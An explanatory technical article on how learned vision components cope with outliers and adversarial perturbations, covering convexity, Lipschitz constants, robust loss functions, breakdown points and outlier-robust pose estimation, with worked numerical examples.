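# Robustness of Learned Vision Components to Outliers and Adversarial Perturbations

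## Outliers, adversarial perturbations and what convexity promises

A learned vision component is a neural network that turns images into labels, depth maps, motion fields or object positions. Robots, cars and photo libraries rely on such components. Outliers and adversarial perturbations are two kinds of bad data that can cause errors in them. An outlier is a label, measurement or pixel that is grossly wrong and does not follow the model that explains the rest of the data, the inliers. An adversarial perturbation is a change of limited size that someone makes to the input to cause a wrong output. Outliers are an old problem in statistics, but adversarial perturbations of deep networks were first reported in 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes changes to an image, small in Euclidean norm, that produce large changes at a network's last layer.

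Much of the theory that provides guarantees relies on convexity, a property of some optimisation problems that lets a computer solve them reliably. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and how much of the theory still applies depends a good deal on the guarantee.

Recent models are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained once and reused unchanged for many tasks. Changing each colour value by at most 3/255 of its range reduced classification accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00% and raised the root-mean-square error of indoor depth estimates from 0.55 to 6.41. Because all the tasks share the same frozen network, a perturbation that fools it can degrade all of them at once. More training data does not reliably fix the problem. *The Impact of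 Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images and found that scale without quality control brought minimal benefit to CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions.

### The network as an estimator

Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the image and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training set holds many images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The residual is the difference between a label and the network's prediction, yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ), and the training loss adds up some function of the residuals, most simply their squares. An optimiser then changes θ step by step to bring the loss down. (A classifier has no residual in the strict sense. Its loss compares a score for each class with the correct class, but the scheme is the same.)

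In statistics, an estimator is a rule that computes an unknown quantity from data, and a learned component involves two of them. Training estimates the weights from labelled images. The trained network, with its weights fixed, estimates a depth or a label from one new image. A property proved for training usually does not hold for the trained network, though it is easy to speak as if it did.

### Where the corruption enters

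Bad data can enter at three places. One is the training labels, as when an annotator picks the wrong class or a depth sensor returns meaningless values at a glass door. These errors damage the learned weights, so the remedies change how the model is trained. One remedy is a robust loss, which grows more slowly than the squared error so that large errors count for less. Another is to find the bad labels and drop them.

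Corruption can also enter between the network and a later fitting step. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) describes the usual arrangement in robotics. A front end, typically a network, locates the wheels and headlights of a car in the image, and a back end computes the car's position and orientation (its pose) from those points. If the front end mistakes something else for a wheel, the back end receives a grossly wrong measurement. Least squares, which picks the pose with the smallest sum of squared residuals, then produces "grossly incorrect results". The remedy is to make the fit in the back end robust, without changing the network. Such outliers are not always random. If a large vehicle passes in front of a robot's camera, most of the tracked points may lie on the vehicle and fit the same wrong motion.

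Lastly, the image itself may change at run time, when the weights are fixed. The remedies are training on attacked images, a proof that covers every allowed change, or a design that limits the network's sensitivity. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* treats corrupted training data and changes at test time as separate problems with separate methods. This distinction is worth keeping because a robust training loss limits how much a bad label affects the weights, but not how much the trained network's output changes when the image does.

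*Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) trains a network, Monodepth2, to predict depth from a single image without depth labels. Training uses the predicted depth to reconstruct the image from a neighbouring view, and the loss measures the mismatch between the reconstruction and the original. Several parts of the loss deal with outliers. The mismatch includes the absolute difference between pixels instead of the squared difference. When there are several neighbouring views, only the best match counts at each pixel, so a surface hidden in one view is not treated as an error. A mask drops pixels that violate the assumption that the camera moves and the scene is static. The loss also includes a smoothness prior on the depth map, a penalty that favours similar values at neighbouring pixels.

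In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) attacked the version of Monodepth2 that learns from stereo pairs. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.02, they moved the whole predicted scene 10% nearer or farther, to within about 0.5% of their target. They could also remove a car from the depth map. Stereo training provides only one neighbouring view, so the best-match rule had only one candidate. But the attack succeeded even though the loss included both the absolute difference and the smoothness prior.

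### Five depth readings and ten thousand pixels

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a wall five times and returns 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 20.0 metres. The mean is 5.6 metres, which is far from every reading, while the median is 2.0. If the last reading were 2,000 instead, the mean would rise to 401.6 and the median would still be 2.0. The mean minimises the sum of squared residuals and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals, so the difference is due entirely to the choice of loss.

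The median protects less well against outliers in many dimensions. Vepakomma considers an adversary who corrupts a fraction p of the points and shifts every coordinate at once. Taking the median of each coordinate separately then leaves an error proportional to p√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Unlike an outlier, an adversarial perturbation changes every input value slightly and in a coordinated way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear score. For example, a classifier might take an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, multiply each pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, add up the products and decide by the sign of the sum. If every pixel changes by 8/255 (about 0.031), upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every change adds to the score, which rises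 by 10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 3.1. If coin flips decide the direction of each change instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is then zero, with a standard deviation of √10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.03.

So the same change per pixel has a hundred times the effect when someone picks the signs. The worst-case shift is the allowed change per pixel times the average absolute weight times the number of pixels, so it grows with the number of pixels even if the change per pixel stays the same. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per pixel needed to turn a score s into −s as 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 100 in the example, so a change of 0.03 per pixel, just within the 8/255 limit, turns a score of 1.5 into −1.5.

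The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels, d. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reports that for linear classifiers and some nonlinear ones, random noise must, with high probability, be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor on the order of √d before it changes the label. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little about the worst case.

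The linear example shows that many input dimensions are enough to cause vulnerability, even without a deep network, but how far it explains deep networks is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against this. An image and its attacked version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one.

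Protection against outliers does not extend to small coordinated changes. Adding 0.03 to all five depth readings raises both the median and the mean by 0.03.

### Convexity, norms and Lipschitz constants

A function is convex if the line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The function x² is convex. Halfway between x = 0 and x = 2, its value is 1, while the line joining those two points on its graph is at height 2. Solving a convex problem means minimising a convex function over a convex set, which is a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Finding the mean by minimising squared residuals is a convex problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that the same is true of every least-squares problem whose predictions depend linearly on the unknowns, whatever the data.

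In a convex problem, every local minimum is global. If a better point existed, the line segment from the local minimum to that point would contain better points arbitrarily close to the local minimum, which is a contradiction. The nonconvex function x³ − 3x has a local minimum at x = 1 but no global minimum, because it decreases without bound as x goes to −∞.

Network training is nonconvex even with two weights. Let the prediction be a·b·x, with a single training example x = 1, y = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit it perfectly, but the squared loss is 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0). The line between the two perfect fits therefore runs below the graph of the loss, which convexity rules out. Such problems are usually left to local optimisation, which can handle very large networks but, in the words of Boyd and Vandenberghe, can "provide no information about how suboptimal the point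 found is".

A norm measures the size of a vector. The max norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre. Around a two-pixel image with values (0.5, 0.5), the max-norm ball of radius 0.1 is the square in which both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the Euclidean ball of the same radius is a disc. The perturbation budget, ε, is the radius of such a ball. It must be stated with its norm, because the same perturbation can have different sizes in different norms. The 8/255 perturbation of the 10,000-pixel image, for example, has a max norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of 3.1.

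Norm balls are convex sets. For a linear score, finding the worst image inside the ball is also a convex problem, and following the signs of the weights solves it exactly. The problem is not convex for a deep network, and Fawzi and colleagues note that finding the smallest perturbation that changes a label is not convex either. An attacker's failure to find a bad image therefore does not prove that none exists.

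The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For 3x, it is 3. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that for a differentiable function with one output, the constant is the steepest slope anywhere. The constant also depends on the norms used to measure changes. The linear score has a constant of 1 for Euclidean changes and 100 for max-norm changes. The attack changes the input by 3.1 in the Euclidean norm and 0.031 in the max norm, so both constants limit the change in the score to 3.1.

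The Lipschitz constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of the functions' individual constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each can magnify a change by a factor of at most 1,024, though the true figure may be far lower. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives such limits for each layer of an image classifier, as a conservative measure of the classifier's instability. For a fully connected layer, the limit is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector.

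### Three promises

Someone who calls a method reliable because its optimisation problem is convex may mean that the optimiser finds the global minimum, that this minimum is close to the true value, or that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Convexity guarantees only the first of these.

The five depth readings show that a global minimum can be far from the truth. Least squares is convex, and its global minimum is at 5.6 metres, which is 3.6 metres from the true depth. Using absolute residuals corrects this error and keeps the problem convex, but the correction works only because four of the five readings are good. If three of them had been 20.0, the problem would still be convex, and its global minimum would be at 20.0.

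When adversarial outliers outnumber the inliers, they can all be consistent with the same arbitrary pose. Even the exact global minimum of a robust fitting problem can then lie arbitrarily far from the truth, and a better optimiser does not help. An algorithm can therefore be proven to return an estimate close to the true one only under certain conditions on the measurements, which Carlone calls estimation contracts.

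A convex training loss does not guarantee that a model's predictions will be stable when its input changes. Logistic regression uses a linear score and a convex training loss, so its training problem has no bad local minima. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of them after an adversarial change of 0.25 per pixel. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can easily read the altered ones.

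A toy example from Fawzi and colleagues shows how a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still fragile. Each image contains a vertical or a horizontal stripe, depending on its class, and the two classes also differ by a brightness offset too faint to see. A linear classifier can separate the classes without error using only the offset, but a tiny change in overall brightness then flips its output. A classifier that used the direction of the stripe would be much harder to fool. Both have zero error on ordinary test images, so accuracy on those images does not measure this difference in robustness.

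Nor does stability bring truth with it. A component that outputs "two metres" for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

### Two senses of "smooth"

A depth map is smooth if neighbouring pixels have similar depths. A network is smooth in a different sense if small changes to its input cause only small changes in its output, which is what a small Lipschitz constant expresses.

The attack on Monodepth2 shows that a depth map can be smooth even if the component that predicts it is unstable under small changes to its input. Godard and colleagues used a smoothness prior that divides the inverse depths by their mean, then penalises differences between neighbouring values, less strongly at edges in the image. Multiplying every depth by 0.9 therefore leaves the penalty unchanged if the edge weights are held fixed. When Wong and colleagues aim to make a scene appear 10% nearer, their target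 depth map is exactly as smooth as the original prediction by the measure used in training. Conversely, a component that outputs the same checkerboard of near and far depths for every image is perfectly stable, but its depth map is extremely rough.

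## Choosing a loss function that limits the pull of outliers

The mean and the median, which gave 5.6 and 2.0 metres for the five depth readings, are both M-estimators. An M-estimator minimises a sum of losses ρ(r₁) + ρ(r₂) + …, where each r is a residual and the user chooses the function ρ. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this class in 1964, and the M stands for "maximum likelihood type".

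The derivative ρ′(r) is the influence of a point with residual r, or how hard that point pulls on the estimate. At the minimum, the pulls cancel. With ρ(r) = r²/2, the influence is the residual itself. At an estimate of 5.6 metres, the faulty reading pulls upwards with a strength of 14.4, and the four good readings pull downwards with an average of 3.6 each. With the absolute loss, every reading pulls with a strength of 1 however far away it is, so the pulls cancel at the median.

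The table lists eight common losses. All are symmetric, so the formulas cover only r ≥ 0. The scale c marks where a residual starts to count as large.

| Loss | ρ(r) | Influence ρ′(r) | Convex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | r²/2 | r | yes |
| Absolute | r | 1 | yes |
| Huber | r²/2 up to c, then cr − c²/2 | r up to c, then c | yes |
| Cauchy | log(1 + r²/(2c²)) | 2r/(r² + 2c²) | no |
| Geman-McClure | 2r²/(r² + 4c²) | 16c²r/(r² + 4c²)² | no |
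| Welsch | 1 − exp(−r²/(2c²)) | (r/c²)·exp(−r²/(2c²)) | no |
| Tukey | (c²/6)·(1 − (1 − r²/c²)³) up to c, then c²/6 | r(1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 | no |
| Truncated squared | r² up to c, then c² | 2r up to c, then 0 | no |

The influence of the squared loss grows without limit, while that of the absolute and Huber losses levels off. The other five losses are redescending, which means their influence rises and then falls back towards zero. No redescending loss can be convex, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) describes using a redescending loss as giving up computational efficiency for the ability to reject outliers completely.

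Among the redescending losses, the Cauchy loss keeps rising as the residual grows, though only logarithmically, while the four below it in the table are bounded.

### One formula for several losses

Barron (2017), in *A General and Adaptive Robust Loss Function*, joined several of these losses into one family with a shape parameter α:

ρ(r, α, c) = (|α − 2|/α) · [((r/c)²/|α − 2| + 1)^(α/2) − 1]

The formula is undefined at α = 2 and α = 0, but it approaches the squared loss as α goes to 2 and the Cauchy loss as α goes to 0. Setting α = 1 gives the Charbonnier loss, a smoothed absolute loss that resembles Huber's. Setting α = −2 gives the Geman-McClure loss, and letting α go to −∞ gives the Welsch loss. The family does not include the Tukey or truncated squared losses.

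With c = 1, lowering α has little effect on the influence of a small residual and a very large effect on that of a big one:

| α | Loss | Influence at r = 1 | Influence at r = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Squared | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | Charbonnier | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 0 | Cauchy | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| −2 | Geman-McClure | 0.64 | 0.015 |

The family is convex exactly when α is at least 1. To see why, write u = r/c and differentiate the loss twice. For α < 2 the result is

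ρ″ = (1/c²) · (1 + u²/(2 − α))^(α/2 − 2) · (1 + (α − 1)u²/(2 − α))

The first two factors are always positive, so the sign depends on the last one. If α is at least 1, the last factor is never below 1. If α is less than 1, it turns negative once u² exceeds (2 − α)/(1 − α), which is where the influence starts to fall. For the Cauchy loss this happens at a residual of 1.41c, and for Welsch at c. (For α of 2 or more, the second derivative is positive everywhere, but the loss is no longer robust.)

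As with least squares, the whole fitting problem is then convex only if the predictions depend linearly on the unknowns. In a neural network, setting α = 1 bounds the influence of each residual but does not remove local minima from the training objective.

### How much corruption an estimate can take

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far off. A single bad reading can do this to the mean. The median and the Huber estimate have a breakdown point of 1/2 when the unknown is a single location, such as the distance to a wall (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025, *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*).

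The breakdown point of a loss with a ceiling depends on the data. Suppose that h good readings lie close together and k outliers all share one far-off value. An estimate among the good readings has a total loss of k times the ceiling, plus the small losses of the good readings. An estimate at the outliers has a total loss of h times the ceiling. The global minimum therefore stays with the good readings as long as h exceeds k by more than the sum of those small losses divided by the ceiling. Klooster and Nielsen derive the corresponding limit for large samples, which is 46.8% outliers for the Tukey loss at its usual setting, with normally distributed inliers and a known noise level. If the good readings are widely spread compared with c, their own losses are high and the limit is lower. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) notes that the limit can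 be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. The Cauchy loss has no ceiling, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) puts the breakdown point of such losses at 1/2.

These figures assume that the outliers lie close together. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* points out that a redescending location estimate can break down only if a fairly compact cluster of points moves away. If an outlier means a point unlike all the others, such an estimate withstands 99% contamination, while the median still breaks down at 1/2. In vision, random mismatches between two images are scattered, but the points that a robot tracks on a passing vehicle form a cluster.

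A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is finite. The readings 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres have a median of 2.0. Replacing one reading can raise the median to 2.1, replacing two can raise it to 2.2, and replacing three can move it anywhere. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) formalises this as the number of observations that must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, and gives that number explicitly for convex losses.

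Klooster and Nielsen prove that when the outliers all lie on one side, the median and the Huber estimate remain wrong however many readings there are. For example, when 40% of the readings are too large, the median of all readings is the 83rd percentile of the good ones, almost one standard deviation too high. By contrast, the Tukey estimate converges to the true value if the outliers lie far from the good data and their share is below the limit above. Depth sensing could produce one-sided errors, such as when a sensor measures the room behind a window instead of the window itself.

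### One distant point against ten

So far we have assumed that only the measured value can be wrong. In regression, the input position can be wrong too, and convex losses then protect much less against outliers.

Ten points at (1, 2) lie exactly on the line y = 2x. Fitting y = mx to these points and an outlier at (100, 0) by least squares gives a slope of 0.002. The Huber loss with c = 1 does no better, giving a slope of 0.001.

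Minimizing the absolute loss gives a slope of exactly 0. The total loss is 10·|2 − m| + 100·|m|, which equals 20 + 90m for slopes m between 0 and 2 and has a minimum at m = 0. The problem is convex, so this minimum is global. The resulting line fits only one of the eleven points.

A point's pull on the slope is its influence multiplied by its input x. The absolute loss limits the influence to at most 1, but the outlier is at x = 100, so its pull is 100, compared with 10 for all the good points together. Statisticians call this effect leverage. A convex loss can bound the pull of an outlying residual, but not that of an outlying input. *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) gives the breakdown point of regression with a convex loss as zero when the inputs can contain outliers.

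The truncated squared loss with a threshold of 1 recovers the correct slope. At m = 2, the good points have zero loss and the outlier has a loss of 1, the maximum for any point. At m = 0, the outlier has zero loss, but the good points have a total loss of 10. The global minimum is therefore at slope 2, and it would stay there if the outlier moved to x = 1,000,000.

But slope 0 is still a local minimum. Near it, the good points' costs are already at the ceiling, so small changes of slope affect only the outlier's cost. Between slopes of 0.01 and 1 the total cost is flat at 11, so an optimiser that follows the gradient does not move. It finds the right slope only if it starts between 1 and 3, though with the convex loss it would always find the wrong one.

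A redescending influence is not always enough to limit the pull of an outlier. With the Cauchy loss and c = 1, the global minimum in this example is at a slope of about 1.90, where the loss is 9.9, compared with 11.0 near slope 0. If the outlier moves from x = 100 to x = 1,000, the loss near slope 1.90 rises to 14.5 and the global minimum moves to a slope of nearly 0. Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Redescending Regression with q-Polynomial Losses* that a bounded and redescending influence does not by itself protect against arbitrary input positions, because the equation for the coefficients contains the factor x. Such protection requires restricting the inputs or giving distant points less weight.

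Such weights can even correct the convex fit. Dividing each point's absolute loss by its distance |x| gives a total loss of 10·|2 − m| + |m|, which is smallest at m = 2. However, this also removes the extra influence of correct distant points, which normally fix a slope most precisely.

In a neural network, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights takes the place of x. A robust loss bounds only the other factor in the loss gradient, the influence of the residual. An image whose prediction is unusually sensitive to the weights can therefore still change them a lot during training, even if the loss is convex and the influence of the residual never exceeds 1.

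### Setting the scale

Most robust losses need a value for c, which should depend on how noisy the good data are. The standard deviation is a poor measure of this noise because outliers inflate it. The five depth readings have a standard deviation of 8.0 metres, although the four good ones differ by at most 0.2 metres.

The usual substitute is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Here the median reading is 2.0, so the distances are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 18, and the MAD is 0.1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed, so the estimated noise level is 0.15 metres.

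The standard cutoffs are 1.345 times the noise level for the Huber loss and 4.685 times for the Tukey loss. In the example these are 0.20 and 0.69 metres, so the reading of 20 metres has no influence on the Tukey estimate. If the standard deviation were used as the noise level, the Tukey cutoff would be 38 metres. The bad reading would then keep about 70% of the pull it has under the squared loss and move the estimate to about 4.7 metres.

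Both multipliers give 95% efficiency on clean, normally distributed data, so the robust estimate needs about 5% more readings than the mean to reach the same precision. The median needs about 57% more. A smaller cutoff protects better against outliers but loses more precision on clean data. Klooster and Nielsen object to choosing the cutoff by its efficiency on clean data, because two estimators that are equally efficient there can behave very differently once outliers appear.

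The MAD has a breakdown point of 1/2, but outliers still bias it. If 20% of the readings are distant outliers, split evenly between the two sides, it comes out about 32% too large. With a redescending loss, overestimating the scale is safer than underestimating it, because a larger scale raises the fit's breakdown point. As the scale estimate approaches zero, every good reading reaches the loss's ceiling, and the fit's breakdown point falls to zero.

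Regression adds a difficulty because the residuals depend on the fit and the fit depends on the scale. Miao and colleagues describe a common solution, the MM-estimator of 1987, which starts from a fit with a high breakdown point and then refines it with a more efficient loss. The data in the line example have no noise, so ten of the eleven points have a residual of zero at slope 2. The MAD is therefore zero too, and someone has to set the threshold by hand.

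### Letting the data choose the shape

Minimising the loss over α and the network's weights together does not work, because lowering α reduces the loss of every nonzero residual and increases none. As Barron explains, the optimiser would make α as small as possible, whatever the data.

His remedy is to turn the loss into a probability distribution. The density of a residual is exp(−ρ) divided by a constant Z(α), which makes the total probability 1. (With a scale c other than 1, the density also includes a factor of 1/c.) Minimising the negative logarithm of this density means minimising ρ + log Z(α), and the second term penalises a small α. At c = 1, log Z is 0.92 for the squared loss and 1.49 for the Cauchy loss. For a residual of 1, the sum is then 1.42 under the squared loss and 1.90 under Cauchy, so the squared loss is better for inliers. For a residual of 10, the sum is 50.9 under the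 squared loss and 5.4 under Cauchy. When choosing between the two, a single outlier at 10 outweighs about 95 inliers at 1.

The scale c needs the same treatment. Without the log c term, which comes from the factor 1/c, the optimiser could reduce every loss to nearly zero by making c very large.

The likelihood exists only for α ≥ 0, because Z(α) is infinite for negative values. This excludes the bounded losses in the family, Geman-McClure and Welsch. *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems* (2020) truncates the integral for Z at a finite residual, so α can also be negative. *Mind the Gap* (2022) also fits α by likelihood, but only between 0 and 2, and then uses the result to weight the measurements.

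Choosing a loss by likelihood favors a good description of all the residuals, which does not guarantee protection against the most extreme ones. Miao and colleagues also choose by likelihood, but from a different family of losses, indexed by a whole number q, that runs from the Cauchy loss at q = 1 towards the squared loss as q grows. In their standard version, for a fixed set of coefficients, the scale estimate explodes once the share of extreme residuals exceeds 1/(2q), which is 50% at q = 1 but only 10% at q = 5. Changing the scale equation restores the limit to 50% for every q, though Miao and colleagues say that a guarantee for coefficients and scale together would need a separate proof.

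### What theory finds when convex and nonconvex losses compete

A nonconvex loss does not always create bad local minima. In *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied linear regression in which a fraction of the measured values is arbitrary. They proved that with a small enough fraction and enough data, many smooth nonconvex losses have only one stationary point, the global minimum, so gradient descent finds it from any starting point. The proof assumes inputs without heavy tails, which rules out points like the one at x = 100.

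Zhang and colleagues tested this with the Welsch loss on 200 simulated points with ten inputs each, running gradient descent from 20 random starting points. With up to 10% outliers, all runs ended at the same solution, but with more they could end at different ones. The estimation error stayed low even with 40% outliers when the scale c was about 3.2 times the noise level. When c was about 1.8 times the noise level, the error rose steeply above 20% outliers, which they attribute mainly to the algorithm missing the global minimum.

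With thousands of unknowns and not many more data points, even the global minimum is noisy, and the classical results for large samples no longer apply. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, derived exact formulas for the estimation error when the numbers of data points and unknowns grow in a fixed ratio. They compared the squared, Huber, Cauchy and Tukey losses, each at its best scale and regularisation strength, on data in which 10% of the labels were noise unrelated to the input. The two nonconvex losses, Tukey and Cauchy, had lower error than the two convex ones, and Tukey had the lowest. Simulations with 1,000 unknowns agreed closely with the formulas.

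The result assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and uncorrupted, so it does not address leverage. It also requires a stability condition, and the Tukey loss needs a small extra term that keeps it growing for very large residuals. The formulas describe the global minimum, which the proof reaches with an algorithm whose starting point uses the true coefficients, and these are unknown in practice. The ranking comes from solving the formulas numerically for one kind of contamination, so it does not show that the Tukey loss is always best.

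Other work in the same setting suggests that a convex loss can limit error without eliminating it. In *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy*, Agiropoulos (2026) finds that when noise is so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, the error of least squares diverges, while that of the Huber loss stays bounded but does not vanish. *Precise Asymptotics for Dense High-Dimensional Huber Regression under Heteroscedasticity* (2026) finds that when the noise level varies with the input, the Huber estimate has a systematic error because it centres on a mixture of the true coefficients and the direction in which the noise level changes.

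None of these theorems covers deep networks, but they make it hard to argue that convex losses are more accurate. The advantage of a convex loss is that, in a linear model, the optimiser is sure to find its minimum.

### Choosing a loss, and noticing a bad choice

If the input positions are reliable and the outliers are few or fall on both sides, the Huber loss or α = 1 with a scale from the MAD is a sensible default. It loses little on clean data, and in a linear model the result does not depend on the starting point. If the outliers are mostly on one side, a redescending loss removes a bias that a convex loss would leave, and the convex fit is usually a good starting point.

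If the input positions may be wrong, the loss should have a ceiling, or distant points should get smaller weights. The convex fit can then be a bad starting point. In the line example, it gives slope 0, which is the wrong local minimum of the truncated loss. It is safer to try several starting points or to use graduated non-convexity, which begins with a convex loss and gradually lowers α, though neither is certain to work. If the scale is uncertain, it is better to start with one that is too large. If more than half of the data may be outliers that agree with each other, no choice of ρ will help without further information.

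Some signs of a wrong choice appear after the fit. If different initialisations give different answers, the loss has several minima, and the one with the lowest loss is the natural candidate. If the estimate jumps when c changes slightly, this suggests that two groups of points support different estimates. When more than half of the points have almost no influence, either the scale is too small or the estimate fits only a minority of the points. If a learned α drops straight to its lower limit, the normalising term may be missing, though very heavy-tailed data can have the same effect.

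Discarding the points with the largest residuals can remove good data and keep the outlier. At slope 0 in the line example, the outlier has a residual of zero and all ten good points have a residual of 2. A better test for leverage is to remove the most distant points and refit. Without the point at x = 100, every loss in the first table has its global minimum at slope 2.

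## Fitting a geometric model when many detections are wrong

The front end, usually a network, matches each feature it detects on a car to a point on a stored model of the car. The back end then searches for the rotation R and translation t that bring the model points onto the detected ones. When both sets of points are three-dimensional, roboticists call this task point cloud registration. Match i pairs a model point aᵢ with a detected point bᵢ, and its residual rᵢ is the distance between bᵢ and Raᵢ + t. A wrong match produces an outlier.

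This problem is nonconvex even without outliers. The predicted points depend linearly on the nine entries of R and the three of t, but rotation matrices do not form a convex set. For example, the average of the identity matrix and a half turn about the vertical axis is a matrix that flattens every object onto that axis, which no rotation does. Even so, a closed formula gives the global least-squares minimum for point clouds with the same noise in every direction, and several other pose problems have reliable global solvers. Outliers make the problem much harder because fitting the model then also requires deciding which matches to trust.

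### Choosing the matches and the pose together

The table lists three common formulations. Carlone associates the first with statistics, the second with computer vision and the third with robotics. The last column shows each one applied to the five depth readings 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 20.0.

| Formulation | Objective | Needs in advance | Best depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least trimmed squares | Smallest sum of the h smallest rᵢ² | Number of inliers h | 2.0 with h = 4 |
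| Consensus maximisation | Largest number of matches with rᵢ ≤ c | Threshold c | Anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with c = 1 |
| Truncated least squares | Smallest sum of min(rᵢ², c²) | Threshold c | 2.0 with c = 1 |

Least trimmed squares depends on correctly setting h, the number of measurements to keep. With h = 5, it keeps every measurement, so it reduces to ordinary least squares and returns 5.6 metres. Consensus maximisation counts how many measurements fit, not how closely they fit, so it rates all estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 metres equally. A least-squares fit to the four selected measurements then gives 2.0 metres.

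If we knew which matches were inliers, we could fit the model with least squares. But 100 matches contain about 10²⁹ different subsets of 50. An algorithm need not try them all, but Carlone cites proofs that least trimmed squares is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. In the worst case, efficient algorithms cannot even guarantee a good approximation to the other two problems. All three are easy with a single unknown, such as depth, because the best subset is always a run of neighbours in the sorted readings. The difficulty grows with the number of unknowns, which is six for a pose and can exceed a thousand for a robot's map.

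Branch and bound solves such problems exactly by ruling out whole regions at once. For example, at any depth between 10 and 20 metres, at most one of the five readings has a residual below 1. Once the algorithm has found a depth that fits four readings, it can discard that interval. *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case number of regions that grows like (D/ε)^d, where D is the width of the search space, ε the tolerance and d the number of unknowns. With a hundred steps per unknown, that is 100 regions for a depth and 10¹² for a pose. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, but the search can still become very large when more than half of the matches are wrong.

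### Reweighting and the Black-Rangarajan duality

Faster methods, such as iterative reweighting, lack the guarantee. Iterative reweighting fits the model by least squares, gives each measurement a weight equal to its influence divided by its residual, refits with those weights and repeats. Under the Huber loss, a residual of size r gets weight 1 if r is at most c, and c/r otherwise. Starting from the mean of the five readings with c = 1, the first reweighting moves the estimate from 5.6 to 3.06 metres, and further rounds bring it to 2.25 metres, which minimises the total Huber loss.

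The truncated squared loss would remove the remaining error, but reweighting cannot reach its minimum when it starts from the mean. This loss gives a weight of 1 to residuals up to c and 0 to larger ones. At the mean of 5.6 metres, the residuals are 3.6, 3.5, 3.7, 3.6 and 14.4, so every reading gets a weight of zero and the method stops. If it had started at 2.5 metres, it would have kept the four good readings and found 2.0 in one step.

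A result known as the Black-Rangarajan duality explains why reweighting works at all. Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019), in *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, state it for robotics, after two decades in which researchers had used it mainly for tasks such as image restoration and optical flow. Minimising the sum of ρ(rᵢ) over the pose is equivalent to minimising

Σ [wᵢrᵢ² + Φ(wᵢ)]

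over the pose and the weights wᵢ together, with every weight between 0 and 1. The function Φ is a charge for ignoring a measurement. Without it, the optimiser would set all weights to zero.

If we plot a robust loss against r² instead of r, the curve is concave, so it is the lower envelope of its tangent lines. The weight w is the slope of a tangent, and Φ(w) is the height at which that tangent meets the vertical axis. At any given r², the height of the lowest tangent is the value of the loss.

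For the truncated squared loss, Φ(w) = c²(1 − w). The expression wr² + (1 − w)c² is linear in w, so its minimum is at w = 0 or w = 1 and equals the smaller of r² and c². For the Geman-McClure loss, scaled as c²r²/(c² + r²), Φ(w) = c²(√w − 1)². Setting the derivative of wr² + Φ(w) with respect to √w to zero gives w = (c²/(c² + r²))², and substituting this weight into wr² + Φ(w) gives the original loss.

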